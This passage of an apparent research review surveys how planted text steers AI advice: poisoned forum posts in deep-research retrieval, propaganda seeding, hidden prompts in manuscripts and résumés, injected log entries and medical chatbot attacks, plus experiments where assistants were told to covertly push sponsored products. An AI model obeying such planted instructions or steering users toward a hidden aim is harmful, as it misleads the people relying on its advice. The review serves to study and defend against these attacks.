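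The researchers also ran the questions through OpenAI's and Google's commercial deep-research systems, but didn't attack them. They couldn't intercept searches on another company's servers and thought it unethical to publish false text on the live web, so they only counted citations. Google's Gemini system cited user-written pages in 623 of its 5,157 citations, or 12.1%. It cited one video about cancelling internet service 19 times. OpenAI's system cited user-written pages in only three of its 748 citations, across 176 reports.

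If OpenAI's system ignores forums, a forum comment can almost never reach its answers. But the system may read forums without citing them, and a passage can affect an answer without being cited. The count also covers only eight platforms, so it would not have included the personal website behind Germain's hot-dog title.

### Blocking, screening and comparing

An obvious remedy is to block sites that anybody can edit. Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight platforms in Co-STORM and ran all the questions again. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, because Co-STORM made no extra searches to replace the missing ones. An automated grader's score for the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that blocking makes reports worse, because such a grader mostly rewards good writing and can't detect when first-hand experience is missing.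 That is plausible, but the measured loss in quality was small. The loss could be larger for the water utility, since engineers who have worked with A's and C's controllers may write about them only on the forum. Blocking would also miss open sites that aren't on the list.

An AI system can keep using forums if it screens each passage. One common filter relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Older attacks often used computer-optimised near-gibberish, which has high perplexity. The researchers compared 300 extracts that contained planted text with 300 ordinary ones of the same length. The planted extracts had lower perplexity, because a language model had written the additions and they read more smoothly than the average Reddit post. A filter that removes surprising text would therefore remove more ordinary extracts than planted ones. Three such detectors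 scored between 0.615 and 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Reversing the filter to remove unsurprising text wouldn't help much at those scores, and it would also remove well-written genuine posts.

A language model could also check each passage for signs of manipulation. Checking only user-written pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking every page would add 33–61%. The researchers calculated these increases but didn't measure how many planted passages the check would catch. The discussion of defences below covers later work on filters and system design.

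In their last test, they compared each successfully poisoned finished report with the clean report for the same question. The average similarity was 0.86–0.89, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Pairs of clean reports on different questions in the same topic scored only 0.72–0.80. A poisoned report therefore doesn't stand out, since the attack changes a sentence or two and the system writes the rest as usual. The comparison slightly overstates how well the attack hides, because two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have given a better baseline. The utility's staff would not have a clean report to compare with the poisoned one.

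### Companies that already try it

Businesses have begun to plant text for assistants to use. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, intended to bias what assistants would later recommend. Most were hidden behind a button that offers to summarise a page. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request that also asks it to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts included whole passages of marketing copy. The companies were real businesses in fields such as health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free software now builds these buttons, so companies need little skill to make them.

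Microsoft counted attempts and gave no success rate. It noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Microsoft also sells an assistant and the security software that looks for these links, so it has reasons to publicise the problem and to describe its assistant as protected.

Unlike C's forum post, these prompts reach the assistant as if its user had typed them, and it may then save them as preferences. A saved note can load whenever the user asks about the subject, so exposure no longer depends on a search engine. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog and, weeks later, commits millions to that company's cloud service on the assistant's advice. If the utility's assistant has stored the control engineers' forum as authoritative,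 it may also give extra weight to anything a stranger posts there, including the post by C's agent.

Germain's hot-dog test used an ordinary web page with no hidden request. He got the idea from Lily Ray, a search-optimisation specialist who told him that companies were doing the same thing all over the web. In an interview with Scientific American, he recalled a study of questions about the best product of some kind, where in roughly 44% of cases ChatGPT cited a list in which a company had ranked itself first. He also invented a ranking of traffic police officers by their hula-hoop skills. The interviewer searched for it during the recording, and Google's AI summary described the imaginary officers.

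Gizmodo pointed out that Google's data showed no search interest in hot-dog-eating journalists, so Germain had no competition at first. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published an article naming herself the winner of a more recent contest, but the chatbot she was targeting still treated Germain as the champion. Germain thinks several blog posts and his own BBC article had reinforced his claim by then, even though the article explained that the title was fake. A single page may therefore be enough when no other page covers the topic, and a correction can strengthen a false claim if a system counts it as another source repeating the claim.

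Google has since added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. The earlier definition, which Search Engine Land preserved, described spam as deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems into ranking content highly. Google's *Latest documentation updates* (2026) dates the change to 15 May and presents it as a clarification that the spam policies had always covered all of Search. The same day, Google published a guide to help site owners appear in its AI features, so it objects only to some ways of writing for those features.

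A site that breaks the policy may rank lower or not appear in the results at all. That could deter a company from filling its own website with fake rankings, but it does less to deter C's agent, because the penalty would fall on the forum, whose owners may not know about the post. The policy does list spam in forum threads as a violation, but a plausible story from an engineer doesn't look like typical spam. The new wording also covers only answers in Google Search, so it doesn't apply to other companies' chatbots or Microsoft's pre-filled links.

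### Propaganda in chatbot answers

The largest suspected case of planting involves the Russian state and the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. A French government agency traced the network's administration to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, accused the network of deliberately targeting chatbots. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did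 neither. Fifty-six answers linked directly to the network's articles.

Researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern got a much lower figure a few weeks later (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*). In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, in four separate sessions of each chatbot at each of two locations, which gave 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% linked to the Pravda network. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Many of the other answers that linked to Pravda warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign, but about a third of them treated the Pravda pages as one side of a set of conflicting reports.

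Much of the gap between 33% and 5% may come from the auditors' prompts. NewsGuard worded two thirds of its prompts to favour or demand the falsehood, while the university team asked plain yes-or-no questions and requested sources. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told DW, the German broadcaster, that neutral prompts had also produced misinformation, though less often than hostile ones. The scoring differed too, as NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a note of caution. Alyukov and colleagues criticise the company for counting such answers together with real endorsements and for withholding its full list of prompts.

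A third audit found that the phrasing of a question clearly affected how often chatbots cited Russian state sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports the audit, which was run by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. The institute examined 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources that the institute attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for slanted ones and 24% for prompts that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. The audit counted citations, not false claims. Most of the sources were outlets such as RT, and only two links led to the Pravda network.

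Timing may also matter, because publicity about a false claim gives chatbots refutations to find. Five of the university team's questions reused claims from NewsGuard's report, which had been public for six weeks by then. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described an informal retest of two of those claims that November, in which ChatGPT and Copilot called both false and linked to fact-checkers. The chatbots may have improved, or those two claims may just have become widely known. All of these audits date from 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models.

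The auditors also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard describes the network's work as "LLM grooming", a term from the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, for flooding the web with text so that language models will repeat it. As evidence of intent, NewsGuard notes that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had few human readers, with fewer than 1,000 visitors a month to its main English site. It also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that spreading such narratives could change AI worldwide. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so Dougan's claim is poor evidence that the method works.

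The team's own explanation for the links is data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches such a subject uses whatever it finds. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced none. The team argues that if the Pravda network had changed the models, its links should have turned up across all kinds of questions. It also argues that a network looking for data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this one copies everything.

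This is good evidence against a broad effect on what the models learned in training. One of NewsGuard's examples fits the same reading. In its report of 6 March 2025, a chatbot cited an article dated 20 February, and a page that new almost certainly came from a live search. But the pattern of links is weak evidence of anyone's intentions, because a network that copies millions of articles will be the only source on many obscure subjects without targeting any of them. The team acknowledges that it can't rule out a campaign aimed at particular voids, and that its sample was small.

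The two explanations are also compatible, as Riddle Russia, a site that analyzes Russian affairs, argued about these same findings. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, similarly attributes some failures to accident and others to deliberate seeding. Both explanations apply to Germain's hot-dog contest. He planted the claim deliberately, and it worked because no reliable source had covered the contest, which never took place. An invented event creates its own data void, since journalists don't cover it until the story has spread widely enough to need refuting.

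If deliberate seeding is the main problem, chatbot companies can exclude the sites involved, though NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding new ones and that its stories also appear elsewhere. If voids are the main problem, Alyukov and colleagues recommend warnings on poorly covered subjects and more support for reliable reporting. Neither remedy would help the water utility much. Nobody publishes articles to report that a controller worked normally, and a single forum post may be all there is to find about a failure at one small plant.

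## What steered advice does to people's choices

An outsider can change an answer without changing a decision. The utility's system might recommend C because of the forum post, but the board might still vote for A. The board might also have chosen C whatever the system wrote. The experiments on planted content described so far measured only answers.

Suppose the system recommends C with probability $r_0$ without the post and $r_1$ with it. The board votes for C with probability $v_R$ after a recommendation of C and $v_N$ after any other answer. If the post affects only whether the system recommends C, it raises the chance of a vote for C by

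$$\Delta = (r_1 - r_0)(v_R - v_N)$$

In the earlier example built on STORM's figures, the first bracket was about 0.22. If the board votes for C 70% of the time after a recommendation and 30% of the time otherwise, the second bracket is 0.4, and the post raises the chance that the board votes for C by about 9 percentage points. The two voting rates are invented, and real ones can come only from experiments on people. The formula also relies on a planted recommendation being no more persuasive than an ordinary one, which may be false if the outsider also supplies the reasons for it.

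### A bookshop assistant with a sales target

In their shopping experiments, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software secretly marked one in five of the books it displayed as sponsored. It chose them at random, so sponsored books were on average no better than the others, and a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

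One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four chatted with an assistant that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For one of these four groups, the assistant showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For the other three, it had instructions to talk people into choosing a sponsored book. One of those three groups also got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, and for another, the assistant also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

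| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

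Instructing the assistant to persuade nearly tripled the share of sponsored choices compared with search, and the five models did not differ significantly in this. Chatting by itself made little difference, and neither did putting a book first.

The detection score is the share of a participant's suspected books that were in fact sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who suspected none. Most people suspected nothing, and only 22.3% of the openly persuaded group reported any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books the assistant had favoured. When the assistant hid its aim, it was less persuasive but still persuaded far more people than placement did, and fewer than one in six of them noticed any bias.

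The models steered people largely by underselling the other books. In the openly persuasive version, they wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often attached caveats to the unsponsored books. They rarely made things up. People chose a sponsored book more often when the model gave more caveats about rival books and described them more blandly. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics during each conversation. Still, the pattern closely resembles the slanted recommendation that C's agent wants, in which every sentence about A may be true.

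After choosing a book, participants could swap it for a dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that persuaded people really wanted their books. The result also shows that little was at stake, since most people in every group preferred one dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. A utility board choosing a control system would presumably be harder to persuade, although its members may know less about controllers than regular readers know about novels.

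The experimenters gave the assistant its promotional aim, which makes it a manipulative model in this report's terms. The 61.2% therefore measures what people do once a model is steering them, and does not show that an outsider could make an honest model steer people as effectively.

### A supplier that writes only about its own product

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that second possibility in an experiment, reported in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* The outsider in it is a supplier that can write only the text attached to its own product. It can't see anything about the user, change the published facts about any product or give the assistant new permissions. The assistant has no hidden aim of its own, and it already knows the user's needs and past experiences. The supplier's text therefore contains only general directions, and the assistant works out the personal reasons for buying.

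The directions steer three things that a helpful assistant does anyway. Target control keeps the supplier's product at the centre of the comparison. With private binding, the assistant connects the product's real features to what it knows about the user. With prospective support, it offers help with the next step, such as a setup checklist for that product. None of this requires a false claim about the product. The directions are still an injection by the test of source authority, because a supplier may describe its product but has no authority over what somebody else's assistant recommends.

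The researchers built 144 decisions from 24 kinds of task, each with two user profiles and three levels of difficulty, and ran the decisions in three research environments for assistants that offer help unprompted. GPT-5 played the assistant. Six language models played the users, and no human took part.

| Environment | Assistant recommended the product | User chose the product | Gain in choices |
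|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 42.9% → 99.8% | 9.5% → 86.9% | 77.4 points |
| TGL | 47.5% → 95.6% | 15.9% → 62.8% | 47.0 points |
| ProPerSim | 36.0% → 73.5% | 27.0% → 60.6% | 33.7 points |

The planted text produced extra recommendations, and the simulated users also accepted a larger share of them. In PARE, they accepted about 22% of recommendations of the product without the attack and about 87% with it, so the assumption behind the formula fails here. Wang and colleagues caution that the two percentages come from different sets of decisions. The gap is probably so large because, without the attack, the assistant in PARE almost never connected the product to the user's own circumstances. In ProPerSim, which feeds the assistant the user's history automatically, the assistant made that connection whenever it recommended the product, and acceptance rose only from 72.6% to about 80%. Part of the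 77.4-point gain in PARE may therefore be due to the unattacked assistant not personalising its advice.

Further tests support this reading. When GPT-5 played the user in PARE, target control alone raised the rate at which it chose the product from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding private binding raised the rate to 79.9%. Adding offers of help instead lowered it to 34.0%, even though the assistant recommended the product in nearly every case.

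To check that the personal reasons mattered and not just the amount of detail, the researchers saved the assistant's written proposals for 43 decisions and showed different versions to simulated users. Proposals without personal reasons averaged 446 words, and users accepted 55.8% of them. Cutting these to 239 words reduced acceptance to 18.6%, but expanding them to 970 words raised it only to 60.5%. When proposals included correct personal reasons, users accepted 90.7% of them at a length of 338 words. Proposals whose set-up did not match what the user needed failed every time, regardless of length.

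Product quality also limited the attack. Simulated users chose the product less often when it was worse than its rivals than when it was better or roughly equal, although the attack always succeeded in some cases where it was worse. Offers of help mattered most for these inferior products. Adding them to the other two directions raised choices by an average of 17.7 points, compared with 2.8 points for superior products.

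In one case, a simulated user needed a gateway, software that controls access to an online service. The supplier's gateway, Rivo, required 154 engineer-hours, compared with 134.4 and 140 for its two rivals, and had weaker monitoring and documentation. The assistant recommended a rival when there was no attack, but under attack it recommended Rivo. It pointed out that Rivo would not force clients to make changes, which the user's previous gateway had done. The assistant also offered to prepare the configuration, and the user accepted.

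Even the inferior products met the user's basic requirements, so the result would apply to C if its controllers could run the plant but cost more or broke down more often. It is not evidence that an outsider could sell the utility a system that cannot dose chlorine.

A smaller test used 25 tasks, each with up to five exchanges, in which the supplier wanted something the user had reasons to refuse. With GPT-5 in both roles, the assistant argued for the supplier's goal in 32% of conversations without the attack and 92% with it, but full consent rose only from two conversations to six. In a separate run with Gemini 3 Pro as the assistant, a user declined to let a company publish a private thank-you message as a testimonial. The attacked assistant suggested leaving out the name of the user's organisation and asked the user to reconsider, but the user refused again.

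Simulated users are a poor guide to how often real people would follow steered advice. In TGL without the attack, the assistant recommended the product about equally often to users played by Claude Opus 4.6 and by Gemini 3 Pro. The Claude users chose it in 1.4% of cases and the Gemini users in 35.4%, although both models were playing the same people. The direction of the effect is more dependable, since users chose the promoted option more often under attack in all 18 combinations of environment and user model.

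### Slanted help with writing, politics and facts

Experiments with people have also tested slanted assistance outside shopping, again mostly with a slant the researchers built in. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant's slant affected the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and shifted the writers' own answers in a survey afterwards.

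*Reactive Writers* (2026), a later study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, suggests how this can happen without anybody feeling pushed. The writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from the ideas the assistant offered. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect. If it is right, a board could weigh every argument in an answer sensibly and still never think about C's maintenance contract.

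*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes an experiment closer to the board's task. Participants divided a budget among four areas of government, got feedback on their plan from a liberal, conservative or neutral model, and then made a final allocation. In a separate task, they gave their opinions on political topics before and after talking to the model. The study concluded that slanted models can influence such decisions. The neutral model declined to take a position on 76% of the questions in a political test, while the slanted models rarely or never declined, so it differed from them in more than its political slant.

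A model that expresses an opinion does not always change people's views. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 participants either debated a controversial topic with a model that held a fixed opinion or read its statements, and their stated opinions barely changed. People in a debate have a position to defend, while someone who asks for help with a text or a budget may not. That could explain why this result differs from those of the other experiments, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

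Asking a system for its reasons may not help either. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment on belief in true and false information, in which 1,192 participants gave 23,840 responses. Deceptive explanations persuaded them more than either honest explanations or deceptive verdicts without explanations. A board that demands reasons from its system could therefore become more confident in a corrupted answer.

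In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience which advisers to distrust. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions alone, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an assistant. For some participants the assistant had argued for the right answer in every earlier conversation, and for others it had always argued for the wrong one.

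When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48%, and the researchers count the two as equally persuasive. The researchers had picked questions that people find hard. In a trial run, students got 47% of them right, about the same as guessing.

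Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, whereas in Oberman's model of advice it builds up gradually. Five conversations may be too few to show a slow increase, but the result suggests that a new adviser can mislead somebody without first earning much trust. The water utility is like the group without feedback, because it may learn only years later whether it chose the right supplier.

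### Labels and warnings

Telling people that somebody is trying to steer them may help them resist somewhat, but most of the effect remained in the bookshop experiment, where the label and the warning lowered sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%. Salvi and colleagues had predicted a clear reduction, but this one was not statistically significant. They ran the labelled and unlabelled versions about three weeks apart, and a rough calculation from their standard errors gives a range from a fall of 12 points to a rise of one.

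After the experiment, the researchers told participants which books the assistant had promoted and why. The share who kept their book then fell by 5.0 points in the labelled group, about as much as in the groups that had seen no label. The researchers suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored but didn't recognise the assistant's arguments as a sales pitch. Similarly, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, disclosure often changed how people rated AI-generated content more readily than what they selected or shared.

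Warnings worked much better in politics. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a model instructed to change their views. Some first read a short notice that language models can have motives of their own and may present one side of an issue. Without the notice, attitudes moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and warnings cut that movement by 48%. Also telling people which side the model would argue gave no detectable extra protection.

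Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found a still larger effect with warnings during the conversation. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. In one condition, an interface marked manipulative passages as they appeared and explained the tactic and the incentive behind it. Beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's objective with the interface than without it.

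Counting only the choices that persuasion added to those in the neutral chat makes the bookshop figures roughly comparable with the others. Persuasion added 34.4 points without the label and 28.7 with it, so the label removed about 17% of the effect. It may have done worse than the other warnings because many people already have political opinions to fall back on, while the book buyers had little to lose by taking a suggestion. Another possible reason is that the political and hidden-objective studies mainly measured what people believed rather than what they chose, although the political questions included one donation choice.

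Some of these remedies suit planted content better than others. A "Sponsored" label can only be added by someone who knows about the sponsor, and C's agent will not identify himself. Smith and colleagues' interface checks the model's answers for emotional pressure and hidden incentives, but an honest system may relay a slanted thread calmly and with no incentive. A general notice like Orchinik and Rand's is easier to use because nobody has to identify the attack first. Orchinik and Rand found that the notice didn't significantly lower people's overall trust in AI, but they did not test whether it also made people slower to accept accurate advice.

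### From a planted document to a real decision

The closest match to the utility's situation is an experiment with real people and working AI agents. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave each of 303 participants three tasks from a set of nine, such as choosing the best job candidate or planning a trip. The researchers had tampered with all nine tasks, five of them through material the agent read, for example a hidden note in a résumé that changed the ranking of candidates. In pilot runs with GPT-4o, the attacks changed the agent's behaviour 98.9% of the time.

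Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The rate was 8.6% with a single notice at the start, 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the task when the output looked suspicious. These figures may not be exact, because the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes.

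The alerts helped most where people could check the output easily. With interrupting alerts, the share of participants who noticed the attack rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web-search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in the trip-planning task, where they had to compare travel options in detail. Some participants who missed the attack said the alerts had made them trust the system more, because they took the alerts as a sign that it was well protected.

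This experiment shows how rarely people notice an attack, but it can't show how many decisions the attack changed, because every participant worked with a corrupted agent and there was no comparison group with clean documents. Some people who chose the favoured candidate might have chosen them anyway, and others may have rejected the agent's ranking without finding it odd. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) did record what people went on to do. In two small tests, 7 of 8 and 10 of 13 participants submitted code with flaws that an outsider had caused the system to add. But that outsider worked through a hijacked account or a malicious browser extension, not a document.

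A brief search of recent preprints found no experiment that compared real people's decisions with and without planted content in the material a model used to advise them. Such an experiment would give everyone the same honest system and the same question, and vary only whether the system retrieved the planted document. The difference in final choices would measure $\Delta$ directly, including any extra persuasiveness that the planted text gives to a recommendation.

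That figure could be higher or lower than the 34.4 points that persuasion added in the bookshop. A planted document usually has less control over a model than the model's standing instructions do, so the steering should be weaker. But people may be less guarded with a system they know has nothing to sell.

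## Editors, recruiters, clinicians and security analysts as targets

Editors, recruiters, security analysts and clinicians judge cases every day, whereas the water utility's board may buy a control system once in a decade. They increasingly use an AI to help, and the party being judged has often written part of what the AI reads. Medicine fits this pattern less well because patients rarely gain from a wrong diagnosis, but a drug's seller gains when a doctor prescribes it.

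| Work | Who can plant text | What the AI has to answer | What the professional sees | What could expose the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | The paper's author | Is this paper good enough to publish? | A draft review and a score | Hidden text in the file; a careful reading of the paper |
| Hiring | The applicant, or a résumé-writing tool | Does this person meet the employer's criteria? | A match label or short summary | Hidden text in the file; a call to a former employer |
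| Security | The intruder | Do these records show an attack? | A one-paragraph summary | The original records; the company's own contact list |
| Medicine | A seller, or anyone who can alter the records or software | What is wrong, and what is the treatment? | A recommendation with reasons | Further tests; the official drug label |

### Hidden text in scientific papers

In peer review, researchers assess a colleague's paper, and an editor or conference chair uses their reviews to decide whether to publish it. Some reviewers now ask a language model to draft the review. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that authors were hiding instructions to such models in their manuscripts. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post drafts. The authors had hidden the instructions in white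 or microscopic type, which people don't notice but software extracts with the rest of the text. In ten papers, the instructions were to write a positive review, in three to recommend acceptance, and in two to do both. The other three papers contained an outline of strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

Lin treats the count of 18 manuscripts as a minimum, because an author can hide text in the version that goes to reviewers and delete it before posting the paper. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who break a ban on AI. Lin replies that a real trap would make the model produce output that reveals its use, such as a review of a different paper, whereas the hidden instructions in all 18 manuscripts were ones that helped their authors. But the wording was often nearly identical, so some authors may have copied it from others without much thought.

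*Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much hidden text changes the score an AI gives a paper. The researchers took wording from real manuscripts and added it to 100 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The version that asked for both praise and acceptance raised DeepSeek's average score from 7.06 to 9.86 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 7.03 to 8.94. It barely changed GPT-5's scores, but a version that outlined strengths and weaknesses raised GPT-5's average from 5.73 to 6.97. Human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.12. When the researchers let a model revise the hidden text for up to three rounds, DeepSeek and Gemini gave nearly every paper full marks, while GPT-5's average stayed at about 7.

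Newer models can be much more resistant. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers, altering the font so that readers saw an ordinary copyright line where software read an instruction. Among papers that a model had first scored below 8, the hidden text raised 70.9% to 8 or more with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 1.8% with GPT-5.4. This comparison somewhat overstates GPT-5.4's resistance, because it gives low scores and many of its papers needed a larger increase to reach 8. Still, the text raised GPT-5.4's score by any amount for only 9.5% of these papers, compared with 76% for Gemini.

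Planted text can also do damage that an average score doesn't show. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), it strongly changed the reviews written by every system tested, including one whose average score moved little. An editor may therefore read a corrupted account of a paper even when its score looks normal. Reviewers also have some influence over this through how they word their requests. In a brief test by Lin, hidden text had no effect when the model was asked specifically for criticisms.

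Conferences have responded with penalties. ICLR's 2026 policy classifies hidden instructions to models as research misconduct. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) announced "cascading desk rejections" for prompt injection and other abuse, meaning organisers can reject papers without review and extend the penalty beyond the offending paper.

### Résumés that address the software

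Applicants have tried the same trick on employers. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy describe résumés from Indeed, the job site where they work. In every case they found, the injected text was hidden in very small white type. An applicant may not know it is there, since a résumé-writing tool could have added it without permission.

Akdemir and Levy tested a system that compares a résumé with each of an employer's criteria and assigns a label from 0, meaning the résumé contains no evidence, to 4. They wrote ten hidden messages and tried each on five OpenAI models with 24 combinations of prompt and output format, for a total of 1,200 experiments. Each experiment used the same 50 applicant-job pairs, which had 485 criteria in total. They counted an attack as successful if it reduced the share of 0 labels by a statistically significant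 amount.

Attacks succeeded in 52.1% of the experiments with GPT-4.1 mini, 9.6% with the full GPT-4.1 and 0.8% with o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. These are not the shares of cheating applicants who would get an interview. The results also depended on the set-up around the model. Some versions that didn't warn the model failed in 54% of experiments, while the best version failed in 4%.

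A false claim of authority worked better than a direct command. An invented endorsement from the employer's chief executive succeeded in 46.7% of experiments, compared with 16.7% for a command to disregard instructions and 8.3% for an appeal on behalf of a charity. The model cannot verify the endorsement from the résumé, but a recruiter could do so with one phone call.

The study measured labels but did not rank the applicants against each other. A recruiter who sorts by these labels would probably see the cheating applicant higher on the list, but the results don't show how many places higher. The hidden résumé note in the earlier experiment on alerts did change a ranking, but the researchers gave no separate success rate for it. A changed ranking also removes some of the evidence of manipulation, because the recruiter may never open the résumé of an honest applicant who was pushed off the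 shortlist, and so can't compare it with the cheating applicant's.

### Logs that an intruder helped to write

Security analysts search logs, the records of every request a company's computers receive, for signs of a break-in. There are far too many entries to read, so some analysts use a language model to summarise them. But an intruder's requests also appear in the logs, and the intruder can choose some of the words in them.

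Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes a test of this weakness. The testers hid an instruction in the part of a web request where a browser normally gives its name. They then asked five small open models to summarise suspicious activity, using log entries that a search tool had retrieved. An attack counted as a success if the summary passed on the intruder's email address as a contact for the incident. This happened in 362 of 2,250 runs, or 16.1%, but the average conceals very large differences:

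| Size of the log collection | One planted entry | One entry disguised as a security alert | Several planted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 entries | 60.4% | 55.6% | 13.6% |
| 50 entries | 0% | 0% (not retrieved) | 14.0% |
| 100 entries | 0% (not retrieved) | 0% | 1.2% |

In two of the four conditions with no successes, the search tool never gave the model the planted entry, so those conditions did not test whether the model would resist it. In the other two, the model received the entry every time and did not pass on the address. Small collections were much more dangerous, and analysts often create them by narrowing a search to the most suspicious events. Small firms with quiet networks also have short logs, and they may have nobody who also reads the original entries.

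All five models were far weaker than the best ones at the end of 2026, although some firms run small models on their own machines to keep security data private. The test also involved no analysts. An analyst who received the false email address could discover the error by checking the company's directory. A summary that falsely reported no problems would be harder to catch, because the analyst would have no reason to open the logs. Emerging Evaluations Project warns that an intruder could use planted text to play down a real break-in, but the test did not measure this.

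### Planted text in medical advice

For *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues wrote 12 conversations between a patient and a medical chatbot. They ran each one three times on each of three small commercial models, both with and without planted text. The models gave an unsafe or unsuitable recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%) with the planted text, compared with 4 of 108 without it. The bad advice persisted at a later follow-up question in 75 of the attacked conversations. For the most dangerous treatments, the planted text cited invented studies or guidelines.

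In a smaller test in October 2025, the researchers tried to get larger models to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five.

These rates don't apply to a false article on the web, because the researchers added the text to the patient's own messages and, in the smaller test, simulated malicious code in the patient's browser. An attacker with that access controls far more than one document among many. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists other places to hide instructions, including images and their metadata, which are closer to what a hospital system would read from a patient's file.

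A doctor would almost certainly refuse to prescribe thalidomide to a pregnant woman. But the attack also worked in all 45 conversations where it promoted red ginseng to patients with conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure. That advice is less shocking, though it could still delay proper treatment. Lee and colleagues didn't test clinicians, so evidence of how doctors respond to plausible mistakes has to come from other experiments.

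### Physicians with wrong advice

The researchers in these experiments planted the errors in the advice themselves, so the results can't show how often an outsider would succeed. But the physicians still received a wrong recommendation from a system they had reason to trust, as they would after a successful attack. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such a recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

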